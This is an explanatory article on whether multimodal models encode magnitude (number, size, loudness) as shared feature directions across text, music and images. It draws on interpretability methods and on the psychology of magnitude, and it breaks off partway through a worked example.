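# Do multimodal models share feature directions for magnitude across language, music and images?

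## How multimodal models represent concepts as directions

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one modality, or kind of input or output, such as text, images, music or speech. The network turns every input into lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space. Much research suggests that the network encodes many concepts as directions in this space, so that moving a point along one direction strengthens one concept. Magnitude, meaning how much or how big something is, seems a good candidate for such a direction because it comes in degrees and appears in language, music and images.

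If a multimodal model has a single direction for magnitude, that direction should respond to the word "huge", a fortissimo (very loud) chord, and a picture filled by an elephant. Narrower directions could be mistaken for it. A size direction shared by text and images would respond to "huge" and the elephant but not to the chord, which is loud rather than large. A loudness direction might respond to both the chord and the word "deafening" but not to the elephant.

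### Embeddings and layers

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. An embedding is the vector that a model computes for an input or for part of one, such as a word or an image patch. An embedding of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a "direction" is a direction in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the space as having one dimension for each neuron in the layer, with each input having a coordinate along each learned direction.

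Each layer has its own vector space. Researchers often find a direction at one layer and reuse it at another because the vectors at both have the same number of dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this does not make the two spaces the same, and that carrying a direction between them requires an explicit map. This matters even more when one vector comes from a picture and the other from a sentence.

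### Three designs, and where a common feature could arise

Much of the evidence comes from paired encoders, two networks that learn together to match items. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million captioned images (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). An image encoder and a text encoder each compute a vector, and a linear projection (a single matrix multiplication) maps each vector into a joint space. According to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025), the smaller of two common versions has 12 layers and embeddings of 512 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and embeddings of 768 numbers.

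CLIP trains on batches of N image–caption pairs. It scores all N × N combinations of image and caption by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers those of the other N² − N. A batch of 32,768 pairs has about a billion combinations.

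*CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to sound. The audio encoder takes a spectrogram of the recording, a grid showing how much energy each frequency band carries at each moment, and turns it into 2,048 numbers. The text encoder turns the caption into 768 numbers. A separate projection then converts each output to 1,024 numbers.

Models that encode each modality separately can only represent a feature as a shared direction after the final projection. *Text-Prompted CLAP* (2026) points out that standard CLAP encodes its two modalities independently throughout, so they have no common space before that projection. Even in the joint space, training does not require shared directions. The objective scores whole embeddings, and a true pair only has to score higher than the false ones, which is possible even when image and text embeddings sit in separate regions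 of the space (the "modality gap").

Captions also limit what the training can align. If the people who write them seldom mention how loud a sound is, training does little to align loudness in the audio with the word "loud". In one of the original tests of CLAP, Elizalde and colleagues had the model match recordings to sentences stating how many people, from 0 to 10, were speaking. It chose correctly about 18 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for guessing. On a standard set of 50 everyday sounds it reached 83 per cent. The researchers attributed CLAP's weakness on speech tasks to its training captions, which mostly describe sound events, scenes, actions and objects. The speaker-counting score measures the model's output and does not show whether the model has an internal direction for number.

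Another design feeds images or sound into a language model. LLaVA and Qwen-VL, two families of openly available models, use a small learned connector to attach an image encoder to a language model. The connector converts the encoder's vectors to the width of the language model's word embeddings, and the converted vectors join those embeddings in the input sequence. "Omni" models do much the same with sound. From the connector onward, the same weights process every modality, so a common feature could form at any of dozens of layers. The feature could also come from the image encoder. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* notes that many such systems use CLIP image encoders. These encoders retain whatever alignment with captions they acquired in their own training. To learn where a common direction in LLaVA originated, researchers would therefore have to check where in the model it first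 appears.

Some models handle only one modality, such as a music generator that produces only audio. Different quantities in such a model, such as loudness and tempo, could share a feature, but that feature could not connect music to images. Comparing a direction in a music model with one in an image model requires a map between their representation spaces, which neither model provides.

Many audio generators take text prompts. *Listen through the Sound* (2025) describes how AudioLDM can be trained with little captioned audio. The model receives CLAP embeddings of sounds during training and CLAP embeddings of text during generation. This substitution works only to the extent that CLAP places the text "a very loud chord" near the sound of such a chord. A link between the word and the sound in such a generator may therefore come from CLAP as much as from the generator.

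### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption behind most of this research is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions and combine them by addition. As a formula:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here x is the embedding, a₁ is the direction for the first concept, and z₁ is its activation, a number for how strongly the concept is present. Most activations are zero for any given input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) formalizes this by requiring that activations are never negative and that at most K of them are nonzero, where K is small. In the paper's example, the embedding of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would be a sum of directions for tennis, each player, England, a decisive victory and so on.

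A layer can have far more feature directions than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to recover every activation to within a fixed error, and nearly that many are necessary. Non-linear decoding can work with about k log(m/k). Because the required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, a layer with a few thousand dimensions could in principle represent vastly more than a few thousand features.

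Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, write an image embedding as a sum of image directions, each multiplied by an activation, and the embedding of its caption as a sum of text directions multiplied by the same activations. They leave open whether the image and text directions for a given concept are the same. Most earlier work with paired encoders had assumed that they are. For the elephant and the word "huge", the question is whether the "large" direction is the same in both sums.

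The hypothesis is less precise than the formula suggests. Yao and colleagues include several claims under the same name: that a concept is a constant offset between embeddings, that a linear formula can read the concept from an embedding, that embeddings are sums of feature directions, and that a concept occupies a flat subspace of one or more dimensions. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others.

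A linear feature can have more than one dimension. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes linearity from one-dimensionality and considers linearity the deeper property. On his account, linearity requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity. The standard examples of multidimensional features are days of the week and months of the year. Language models arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and Yao and colleagues cite *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) for the finding that no single direction is enough to represent them. Magnitude is ordered from less to more, so a single direction is plausible, but we would have to measure whether one is enough.

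### A worked example with two features

Suppose a layer has just two dimensions and encodes two features. The direction for "large" is (1, 0) and the direction for "animal" is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and they are not at right angles. A picture of an elephant activates "large" at 3 and "animal" at 2, so its embedding is

3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6).

An embedding's position along the "large" direction overstates how large an animal is, because the "animal" direction points partly the same way. We calculate this position by multiplying the embedding and the "large" direction coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. For the elephant's embedding, (4.2, 1.6), this gives 4.2, but 1.2 of that comes from the elephant being an animal. A mouse, with "large" at 0 and "animal" at 2, has the embedding (1.2, 1.6) and would come out as somewhat large.

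The remedy is to read "large" with a vector at right angles to "animal". With (1, −0.75), the elephant gives 4.2 − 1.2 = 3 and the mouse gives 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. For "animal", the vector (0, 1.25) gives 2 for both. Garg and colleagues draw the same situation with "cat" and "happy" as the features, and they use separate names for the vector that writes a feature into the embedding and the vector that reads it out. In the elephant and mouse example, the write and read vectors for "large" are about 37 degrees apart, although the readout is perfect.

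Reading and writing vectors also change differently when the coordinates change. Stretching the first axis tenfold turns the writing vector for "large" into (10, 0) and the reading vector into (0.1, −0.75). Yao and colleagues complain that interpretability studies regularly treat the two as the same kind of object because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. A study can legitimately measure the angle between them only after it has defined angles in that space. Anyone comparing a "loud" vector from one study with a "large" vector from another should first check whether each is a reading or a writing vector.

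### Finding directions: probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe finds a reading vector from labelled examples. The experimenter collects inputs whose quantity is known, such as pictures of 1 to 50 dots, records the embedding x of each at some layer, and fits weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c best approximates the number of dots. The formula is then tested on new pictures. Probing takes little compute, but it finds only quantities the experimenter has labelled. A good score shows that the number can be read from the embedding, but not that the model uses it.

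A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each entry in the list, called a latent, has a fixed direction and an activation that varies with the input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model and examined one list of 4,096 latents in detail.

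The version in widest use here, the Top-K SAE, has two parts:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts a learned constant vector b from the embedding x and multiplies the result by a matrix E to give each latent a score. The Top-K rule keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies the resulting scores by a matrix D, whose columns are the latents' directions, and adds b back. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes this as "selecting K vectors from n" and rebuilding the input as their weighted sum. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one, over many inputs.

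Earlier SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used a penalty on the sum of the activations instead of a fixed K. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. This is partly why Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) preferred Top-K in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, where they scaled the method to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Shrinkage makes it harder to measure how an activation grows with loudness or size. Top-K also distorts this measurement, because a latent that responds weakly to a moderately loud sound is set to zero whenever K other latents have higher activations.

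In the elephant example, with b left out and K set to 2, the list might contain "large", "animal" and a few other latents. If the encoder has learned the two reading vectors, it scores "large" at 3 and "animal" at 2. As long as the other latents score lower, the Top-K rule discards them and the decoder returns exactly (4.2, 1.6). If the encoder instead reused the decoder's own directions, the scores would be 4.2 and 3.8, and the rebuilt vector would be (6.48, 3.04), far from (4.2, 1.6).

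A list with a single latent pointing straight at (4.2, 1.6) would reconstruct this picture's embedding just as well, with one activation instead of two. That latent's natural label would be "elephant picture", and the list would no longer have a latent for "large". Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely long list with one latent for every possible embedding, which would give perfect reconstruction without capturing any structure.

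Peng and colleagues explain why an SAE with a limited number of latents might avoid merging concepts that often occur together. In their example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then have no word for a tree standing alone. Varied inputs favour separate words. By the same reasoning, a separate "large" latent should be useful once the training data contain large things that are not animals and animals that are not large. With data from two modalities, however, an SAE may give one concept different latents for images and for text (the "modality split").

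### Activation strength is not magnitude

Every feature's activation varies in strength, but a strongly active latent does not necessarily encode a large amount of something. The terminology makes the two easy to confuse. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a large collection of SAEs for a Llama language model, calls an SAE's activations the "magnitude" of its features, a usage unrelated to magnitude as a concept. A "cat" latent at 8 rather than 2 indicates that the text is more about cats, which may be any size. If activation strength were enough to make a direction represent magnitude, every direction in every model would be a magnitude direction.

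A latent can respond to the topic of size without encoding magnitude. It could respond equally to "a tiny ant" and "a huge elephant", whereas a magnitude direction has to put them in order. SAE activations cannot go below zero in the usual designs, so a scale from small to large might appear as one latent that rises with size, or as separate latents for "small" and "large". A probe's reading can be negative, so it does not need to split the scale in this way.

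Raw activations can't be compared directly across SAEs either. An activation of 3 on a direction of length 1 contributes as much as an activation of 0.3 on a direction of length 10. *Llama Scope* therefore resets every direction to length 1 after each training step. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report the convention they use. Even if two SAEs use the same convention, an activation of 3 on "loud" in a music model and an activation of 3 on "large" in an image model have no common unit.

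A model could also encode a quantity in the length of the whole embedding. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 before comparing it with others. If a larger object only lengthened the vector, this scaling would erase the difference.

### What makes a feature interpretable

SAE latents have no labels, so a researcher looks at the inputs that activate a latent most and writes a description, such as "large objects". A feature counts as interpretable when its description predicts both when the feature is active and how changing its activation affects the rest of the model. This criterion follows Bricken and colleagues, who also ask that the two predictions agree. If a latent responds to large objects, raising its activation should make a captioning model output "enormous" more often, but not "grey".

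When descriptions of features fail, they are usually too broad. Gao and colleagues recount a case from earlier work in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" got a high score because it covered every case in which the feature was active, even though it also covered thousands in which the feature was inactive. Anthropic distinguishes a feature's specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active, from its sensitivity, the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. The team found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires finding every place the concept occurs, including those the feature misses.

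A latent's strongest images might show elephants, container ships and cathedrals. The label "large objects" would fit them, but so would "outdoor scenes" and "big grey shapes". Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence. They rate it higher if it predicts activation on new inputs, and higher still if it holds for hard negatives, which are inputs chosen to separate the label from similar ones. Here those could be a toy elephant beside a teacup, or an ant photographed so closely that it fills the frame. The ant would also test whether the latent responds to the animal's size or to the area it takes up in the picture.

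The other half of the definition requires intervention. In steering, the experimenter adds a direction to the model's internal vectors and observes the change in the output. When the experimenter edits an SAE activation, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the resulting difference to the original embedding. Replacing the embedding with the SAE's reconstruction, which is never exact, would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error. They also describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that was inactive before the intervention. Steering a model towards "enormous" would therefore show that the direction can produce the word, but further tests would be needed to show that the model relies on that direction when it processes an image of an elephant.

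## What counts as magnitude, and whether it is one concept

A fortissimo chord has a lot of sound and an elephant has a lot of bulk. Psychologists have long asked whether the two amounts have more in common than the phrase "a lot", and have studied the question in adults, newborn babies, rats and monkeys. Anyone who looks for a magnitude direction in a model also has to choose which quantities to compare and how to keep everything else constant.

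### The quantities

A quantity is one kind of magnitude, such as number or duration. The table lists the main quantities and the forms they take. It also includes degree words, which modify words for all of these quantities but are not quantities.

| Quantity | In text | In music | In still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "twelve", "12", "several" | how many notes or instruments play | how many objects appear |
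| Size | "huge", "three metres tall" | only clues, such as the sound of a large bell | area in the picture, or the real size of the thing shown |
| Duration | "brief", "two hours" | length of a note, a rest or a piece | only clues, such as the light trails of a long exposure |
| Loudness | "deafening" | sound level, and the tone colour of forceful playing | only clues, such as people covering their ears |
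| Brightness | "dazzling" | only by metaphor, as in a "bright" trumpet | light level of the picture or of the scene |
| Speed | "quickly" | tempo | only clues, such as motion blur |
| Degree words | "very", "slightly" | none | none |

Number is the only quantity in the table that all three modalities can present directly. Clues are the only way to convey size in music or loudness in a still picture. Comparing size in pictures with loudness in music changes both the quantity and the modality, so if the comparison fails, we can't tell which change was responsible.

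Degree words need separate treatment because their effect on magnitude depends on the word they modify: "very large" is larger than "large", but "very small" is smaller than "small". A latent that is equally active on "very large" and "very small" tracks distance from the middle of the scale rather than magnitude.

### What could be shared

Sharing within one quantity means that a model represents that quantity the same way in two modalities. For example, a picture of twelve dots and the word "twelve" would have the same position along one number direction. Sharing between quantities means that a model uses a common code for different quantities, such as loudness and size. This can happen within a single modality, since an image encoder trained without text could use one direction for both the size and the brightness of a shape.

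Evidence that people match one kind of magnitude across senses doesn't show that they link different kinds of magnitude. Lourenco and Longo (2010), in *General Magnitude Representation in Human Infants*, mention several experiments in which babies matched the number of things they saw to the number of sounds they heard, along with one study that disputes the finding. Even if the babies did match them, they might not have linked number to size at all.

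The most ambitious claim is that there is a single abstract concept of "more" that applies to any quantity. This could mean that all quantities share a scale, on which the loudness of a chord and the size of an elephant both have a position. It could also mean only that they share a relation, "this one exceeds that one". The shared relation is a much weaker claim, because we can know that one chord is louder than another, and that an elephant is larger than a mouse, even if there is no answer to whether the chord is louder than the elephant is large.

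### How much and what kind

Not every ordered scale is a scale of magnitude. In *On the psychophysical law*, Stevens (1957) separated scales of "how much", which he called prothetic, from scales of "what kind" or "where", which he called metathetic. His prothetic scales include loudness, brightness, heaviness, duration, length, area and numerousness, and his metathetic scales include pitch, visual position, inclination and proportion. The names reflect his guess that a louder tone adds excitation in the nervous system, while a higher-pitched tone moves the excitation to a different place. He admitted that too little was known about the physiology and preferred to classify scales by how people behave when judging them.

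Stevens gave four behavioural tests. The main one concerns the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. On a metathetic scale, all just noticeable differences feel about equally large, whereas on a prothetic scale they feel larger towards the top. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) gives an example in sones, a unit of perceived loudness. Tones of 100 and 101 sones differ more in loudness than tones of 1.0 and 1.5 sones, yet listeners would confuse the louder pair more often.

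The other tests look for distortions that appear on prothetic scales. People who sort stimuli into supposedly equal categories make the low categories too narrow. They tend to judge the second of two equal stimuli as the greater. And when they divide a range into equal-seeming steps, the result depends on whether they go up or down the range. In an experiment with a 40-decibel range of loudness, the midpoint was 5 to 8 decibels higher when the listener heard the tones in ascending order.

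On prothetic scales Stevens also found a regular relation between the stimulus and the sensation, the power law:

perceived magnitude = k × (physical magnitude)ⁿ

The exponent n differs between quantities. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents* gives 1.0 for the length of a line, 0.7 for the area of a square and 0.33 for the brightness of a patch in the dark. Doubling the line's length therefore makes it look twice as long, but doubling the square's area makes it look about 1.6 times as large, and doubling the light from the patch makes the patch look about 1.26 times as bright.

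People can also match one quantity directly to another, for instance by adjusting a light until it seems as bright as a tone is loud. *Saccades compress space time and number* (Burr, Ross and colleagues, 2010) recounts that the ease of such matches, together with the power law, suggested to many that the mind has a common metric. Quantities with different exponents could still share a metric, because each could map onto it along its own curve. But doubling each physical quantity would change its perceived magnitude by a different factor, so an experimenter has no reason to expect a model to respond equally to a doubled area and a doubled sound pressure.

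### The hard case of pitch

Pitch resembles a magnitude in that notes have an order, English calls them "high" and "low", and higher notes have more vibrations per second, but a high note does not sound like more of anything. Warren, in *pitch*, a post to a mailing list on hearing research, repeats a colleague's observation that we say "more loudness" but not "more pitch". Warren objects that Stevens himself had helped to build a scale of pitch, the mel scale, from people's direct quantitative judgments. Stevens had, but people can make such judgments about something that is not an amount. He took the mel scale as evidence for his classification, because just noticeable differences in frequency are about equal when measured in mels.

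This makes pitch a good control for work on models. If a direction orders notes from quiet to loud, and also orders equally loud notes from low to high, it may encode position on any ordered scale, or perhaps the energy in the upper frequencies. The label "magnitude" would then be too narrow or wrong. Higher pitch can also go with smaller size, since large animals and large instruments tend to make low sounds. A model that has learned this might place a high note nearer to "small".

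Brightness raises a different problem. Van Opstal and Verguts (2013), in *Is there a generalized magnitude system in the brain?*, use it as an example of a scale with no natural "more" end, because a darker grey is further from white and a lighter grey is further from black. They call such scales metathetic and cite Stevens, although he classed brightness and lightness as prothetic. Their worry is still reasonable, because for black ink on white paper the darker mark is arguably the greater one.

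### Walsh's Theory of Magnitude

The best-known argument for a single system is ATOM, which Walsh (2003) set out in *A theory of magnitude*. Walsh observed that space, time and number had been studied in three separate literatures, and proposed that one generalized magnitude system handles all three. He placed this system in the parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, and argued that we need it for action. To catch a ball, for example, a person has to combine how far away it is, how fast it is moving and how long it will take to arrive.

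An earlier experiment by Meck and Church had supported the same conclusion for time and number. Rats trained to tell two durations apart applied what they had learned to the number of events, treating one event as equivalent to about a fifth of a second. The proposed mechanism was an accumulator that adds up pulses, with one stream for time and another for events.

According to *Compatibility between Physical Stimulus Size and Left-right Responses*, ATOM also predicts that "bigger, faster, brighter, further" in one domain will correlate with the same in another. In *Number, time, and space are not singularly represented*, Hamamouche and Cordes (2019) note that nobody had clearly set out the theory's other predictions, and they derive six. People should judge time, space and number with similar precision. The quantities should interfere with one another, and a rule learned on one should transfer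 to the others. Emotion or distraction should bias all three judgments in the same way. All three should also relate to mathematical achievement in the same way. Finally, they should activate the same brain tissue and deteriorate together after damage.

Some evidence from infants fits the idea of a single magnitude system. In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, Xu and Spelke (2000) found that babies could tell 8 objects from 16 but not 8 from 12. Other teams found the same limit for size and duration, with babies of that age detecting a ratio of 2 to 1 but not 3 to 2. Lourenco and Longo were cautious about this parallel. Attention or memory could impose the same limit on three separate systems. The limit also doesn't hold for very small numbers, since babies can tell 2 objects from 3, a ratio of 3 to 2.

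### The infant transfer experiments

To test directly whether magnitude is one concept, Lourenco and Longo taught babies a rule about one quantity and checked whether they expected it to hold for another. They measured looking time, because babies who have grown bored with a pattern look longer at something that breaks it.

The first experiment showed that nine-month-olds could learn such a rule. Each of 36 babies saw pairs of rectangles that differed in size, number or duration by a ratio of at least 2 to 1. For one baby, the larger rectangle might always be black with stripes and the smaller one white with dots. The display repeated until the baby's looking time had fallen by half or the trials ran out. The babies then saw new pairs that either kept the rule or reversed it, and 29 of the 36 looked longer at the reversals.

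The second experiment, with 72 other babies, changed the quantity between learning and test. A baby who had learned that larger rectangles were black and striped might now see a bigger group of white dotted rectangles beside a smaller group of black striped ones, which would violate the rule if it was about "more" in general. The babies looked longer at the violations in all three pairings: 18 of 24 did so for size and number, 19 of 24 for size and duration, and 16 of 24 for number and duration. Their looking time also recovered at the first test trial whether or not it kept the rule, so they had noticed the change and were not simply failing to tell size from number.

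Lourenco and Longo report that transfer worked equally well in both directions, but with only 12 babies per direction, the experiment was unlikely to detect a moderate difference. In the weakest group, which was tested on transfer from number to duration, only 7 of 12 babies looked longer at the violations. In kindergarteners, however, *Space and time in the child's mind* describes a strong asymmetry between space and time.

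These experiments used only visual stimuli, so they test sharing between quantities but not between modalities. Lourenco and Longo note that a rectangle might look bigger when it stays on the screen longer, in which case the babies would have learned only a rule about size. They suggest a test across vision and hearing, where such an illusion is less likely.

Bonn, Netskou and colleagues (2019) tested associations between hearing and vision in *The association of brightness with number/duration in human newborns*. They played 48 newborns sequences of sounds that grew or shrank in number and duration while the babies watched shapes. On average, the babies looked longer when the brightness of the shape changed along with the sounds. Number and duration always changed together, so either could have produced the effect.

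The transfer result also provides little evidence for a common scale, though it is good evidence for a common relation. The babies always saw two things side by side and only had to learn that the greater one was striped. They never had to judge what duration matches a given size.

### The case against one system

Van Opstal and Verguts first argue against a common scale. If loudness, duration and the meaning of a numeral were all converted to one scale, there should be a fixed rate for converting between them. The rats' fifth of a second per event seemed to be such a rate, but later work found that no single rate fits all the observations. In people, numbers on a screen affect how wide the hand opens to grasp something, and the effect depends on which other numbers are used on that trial. Judging number also requires separating a scene into individual objects before counting them, which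 judging brightness does not.

Bonn and Cantlon's version of the theory, as Hamamouche and Cordes summarize it, avoids the exchange-rate objection because it treats ratios as the common currency. "Twice as long" can match "twice as many" without a rate for converting seconds into objects.

Van Opstal and Verguts's other main argument is that the similarity arises in the decision rather than from a common representation. People choose the greater of two things faster when the difference is large, whether they are comparing numbers, weights, brightness or even social status. Many took that as a sign of a common representation, but in Van Opstal and Verguts's simulations, a network that learns to compare any type of stimulus develops the effect in the connections that lead to the decision. Recordings from monkeys fit their account. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex showed no correlation between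 their preferences for length and for duration, but their preferences for a response, such as "choose the green one", were strongly correlated across the two tasks.

Brain imaging has the same difficulty. *Magnitude Processing in the Brain* reports overlapping activity for time, space and number and interprets it as support for ATOM, but acknowledges that participants were discriminating between magnitudes as well as representing them. The overlap may therefore come partly from the discrimination task. Similarly, if we ask a model which of two pictures has more dots and which of two tones is louder, a direction common to both tasks may represent the answer "the first one" rather than magnitude.

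Other findings separate the quantities more clearly. Magnetic stimulation of the left parietal cortex slowed people's judgments of number but not duration, and people with Parkinson's disease were worse than people without it at judging duration but not number. *Independent adaptation mechanisms for numerosity and size perception* reports that people adapt to number and size separately. Adaptation here means that after long exposure to a high value, the next stimulus seems lower.

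Quantities often interfere with each other, but not always in the way ATOM predicts. *The effect of magnitude in a simultaneous duration assessment task among children* (Gottlieb and Zakay, 2023) found the expected pattern in children aged 7 to 12, who judged stronger lights to last longer. *A Bayesian Perspective on Accumulation in the Magnitude System* (Martin, Wiener and van Wassenhove, 2017) found that changes in area and number did not affect judgments of duration, and that people underestimated area and number when displays lasted longer. If more of one quantity registers as more of another, as ATOM predicts, people should have overestimated them.

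Hamamouche and Cordes argue that a common system is plausible in infancy but gives way to separate systems by middle childhood. Adults can tell apart areas in a ratio of 9 to 10 but numbers only down to 8 to 9, and the two abilities mature at different ages. Defenders of the common system reply that experiments usually present time as a sequence and the other quantities all at once, and one study found similar precision for all three when it presented everything in sequence. But this difference in presentation can't explain the gap between number and area, which remains when both appear at once. *Top-down determinants of the numerosity–time interaction* reports that infants also treat duration differently from size and number. At four months, they recognize increasing sequences of all three, but decreasing sequences only of duration.

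Overall, the evidence favours something weaker than ATOM. Quantities interact, and people of all ages can match "more" of one quantity with "more" of another, but separate codes that are combined for comparisons would explain most of this. A model could easily have the same arrangement, with a direction for each quantity in its earlier layers and a shared one for comparisons in later layers.

### What else changes when a quantity changes

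More dots usually cover more area. Because of this correlation, some researchers think infants do not perceive number at all, only continuous quantities, such as area, that vary with it. An image model could also represent area instead of number. The following pair of pictures separates the two.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dots | 8 | 16 |
| Radius of each dot (pixels) | 10 | 5 |
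| Total area (square pixels) | about 2,513 | about 1,257 |
| Total outline (pixels) | about 503 | about 503 |

A direction for number should rank B above A, one for area should rank A above B, and one for total outline length should rank them equally. If the dots are white on black, average brightness increases with their total area, so A is also brighter.

One pair isn't enough, because B also has smaller dots, and a direction for "small dots" would rank the pictures in the same order as a direction for number. A second pair, with dots of radius 10 in both pictures, removes the difference in dot size but keeps the difference in number. Density still differs, since sixteen dots in the same frame sit closer together, but spreading them over twice the space removes that difference. Lourenco and Longo used both strategies in their displays. In some, they made total area and outline equal, and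 in others, the more numerous group had less of both on half the trials. They could not fully control the spacing.

A larger whole number never has fewer digits than a smaller one, so a model might order 7, 70 and 700 by length rather than value. In *A theory of magnitude and number learning*, Law, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2026) trained one pathway of a network to repeat arbitrary sequences in order, and it came to encode sequence length regardless of the items. They see this as a possible precursor of number concepts, but it is also a reason to test language models on numerals with the same number of digits, such as 312 and 897. Number words help too, because a larger number can have a shorter name, as "ten" is shorter than "seven".

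Turning up a recording increases its signal energy, which quadruples when the amplitude doubles. The ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, so two tones of equal energy can differ in loudness. An orchestra playing fortissimo keeps its forceful tone colour when someone turns the recording down, so a model that still places the quieter recording near "loud" is responding to more than energy. A long note also delivers more total energy than a short one at the same level.

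Words for opposite ends of a scale differ in how often people use them. We ask how long a film is, not how short, and this neutral use makes "long" more frequent. A probe trained to separate "long", "big" and "high" from their opposites could therefore partly be detecting word frequency. Adding "gigantic" and "small" to the test reverses the relation between magnitude and frequency, because "gigantic" is much rarer than "small".

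These side effects can coincide across modalities. An image of many white dots on black has more bright pixels than one with few dots, a loud chord has a stronger signal than a quiet one, and a long numeral has more digits than a short one. A direction whose activation rises in all three cases may track only the amount of input. Using black dots on a white background, equal-energy tones that differ in loudness, and numerals of equal length would rule out that explanation.

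## What it means for two modalities to share a feature

Researchers use "shared feature" in at least five senses. Suppose a model has one number direction for text and one for images. The two may be active together on matched inputs (co-activation), or they may point the same way (same direction). A probe fitted on text may also work on images (transfer). The numbers may be arranged alike in both modalities, even if they lie in different parts of the activation space (same relations). Later layers may also use the two directions in the same way (same use). A model can meet only one of these conditions, so the claim that text and images share a number feature means little unless we know which one the researchers tested.

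### Five relations and their measures

To measure co-activation, Lee and colleagues train one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. They run both on matched images and captions, and correlate the activation zᵢ of each image latent with the activation zⱼ of each text latent:

c = covariance(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (standard deviation of zᵢ × standard deviation of zⱼ)

A correlation near 1 means the two latents rise and fall together. It ignores scale, so a text latent at 1, 3 and 5 correlates perfectly with an image latent at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) proposes that a truly shared concept should have the same average squared activation in both modalities, which does depend on scale. Correlation also can't distinguish one shared concept from two concepts that often occur together. If most of the large things in a photo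 collection are elephants, an "elephant" latent for images will correlate with a "large" latent for text.

For same direction, the measure is the cosine similarity of the two directions u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Comparing feature directions is different from comparing embeddings. A photo of an elephant and the caption "a huge elephant" could have similar embeddings because both are about elephants, and that similarity would give no information about size. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) separately compares happy sentences with happy images ("same pole") and the text steering vector for happiness with the image one ("same direction"). In one experiment, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) compares whole representations by optimizing an image until its vector has a high cosine similarity with that of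 a word such as "Jupiter", then checking whether a different model recognizes Jupiter in the image.

To test transfer, an experimenter fits a linear probe, w·x + c, on sentences that mention numbers and applies it unchanged to embeddings of pictures. A rank correlation is high if pictures with more dots get higher readings, whereas a low average error also requires twelve dots to give a reading near 12. The modality gap can add a constant to every reading. Subtracting each modality's mean embedding can remove this constant. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, made this correction when they tested a direction from one kind of image on another.

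Same relations does not require the two sets of embeddings to be in the same place, or even in the same space. Let X hold the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 9 in text, one per row, and let Y hold their embeddings in pictures. Procrustes analysis finds the scaling s, rotation R and shift t that bring X as close as possible to Y:

M² = min ‖sXR + t − Y‖²

If M² is zero, the two arrangements have exactly the same shape. Canonical correlation is more permissive, because it allows any linear map, including one that stretches some axes more than others. It looks for the weighted sum of coordinates on each side that gives the highest correlation,

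ρ = max corr(Xa, Yb),

and then repeats the search for further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Representational similarity analysis needs no map. It lists the distances between all pairs of items in each modality, which makes 36 distances for nine numbers, and correlates the two lists.

Whether a model uses a feature the same way in two modalities depends on what later layers do with the feature, so measuring this requires an intervention. If adding a number direction makes the model report more objects in both a picture and a story, the model uses that direction the same way in both modalities, at least for that kind of question.

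### A worked example

Suppose an embedding space has three dimensions, and a mouse has size 1, a dog 3 and an elephant 5. If text encodes size along (1, 0, 0), the captions for the three animals have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0). If images encode size along (0.6, 0.8, 0), the pictures have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8, 0), (1.8, 2.4, 0) and (3, 4, 0).

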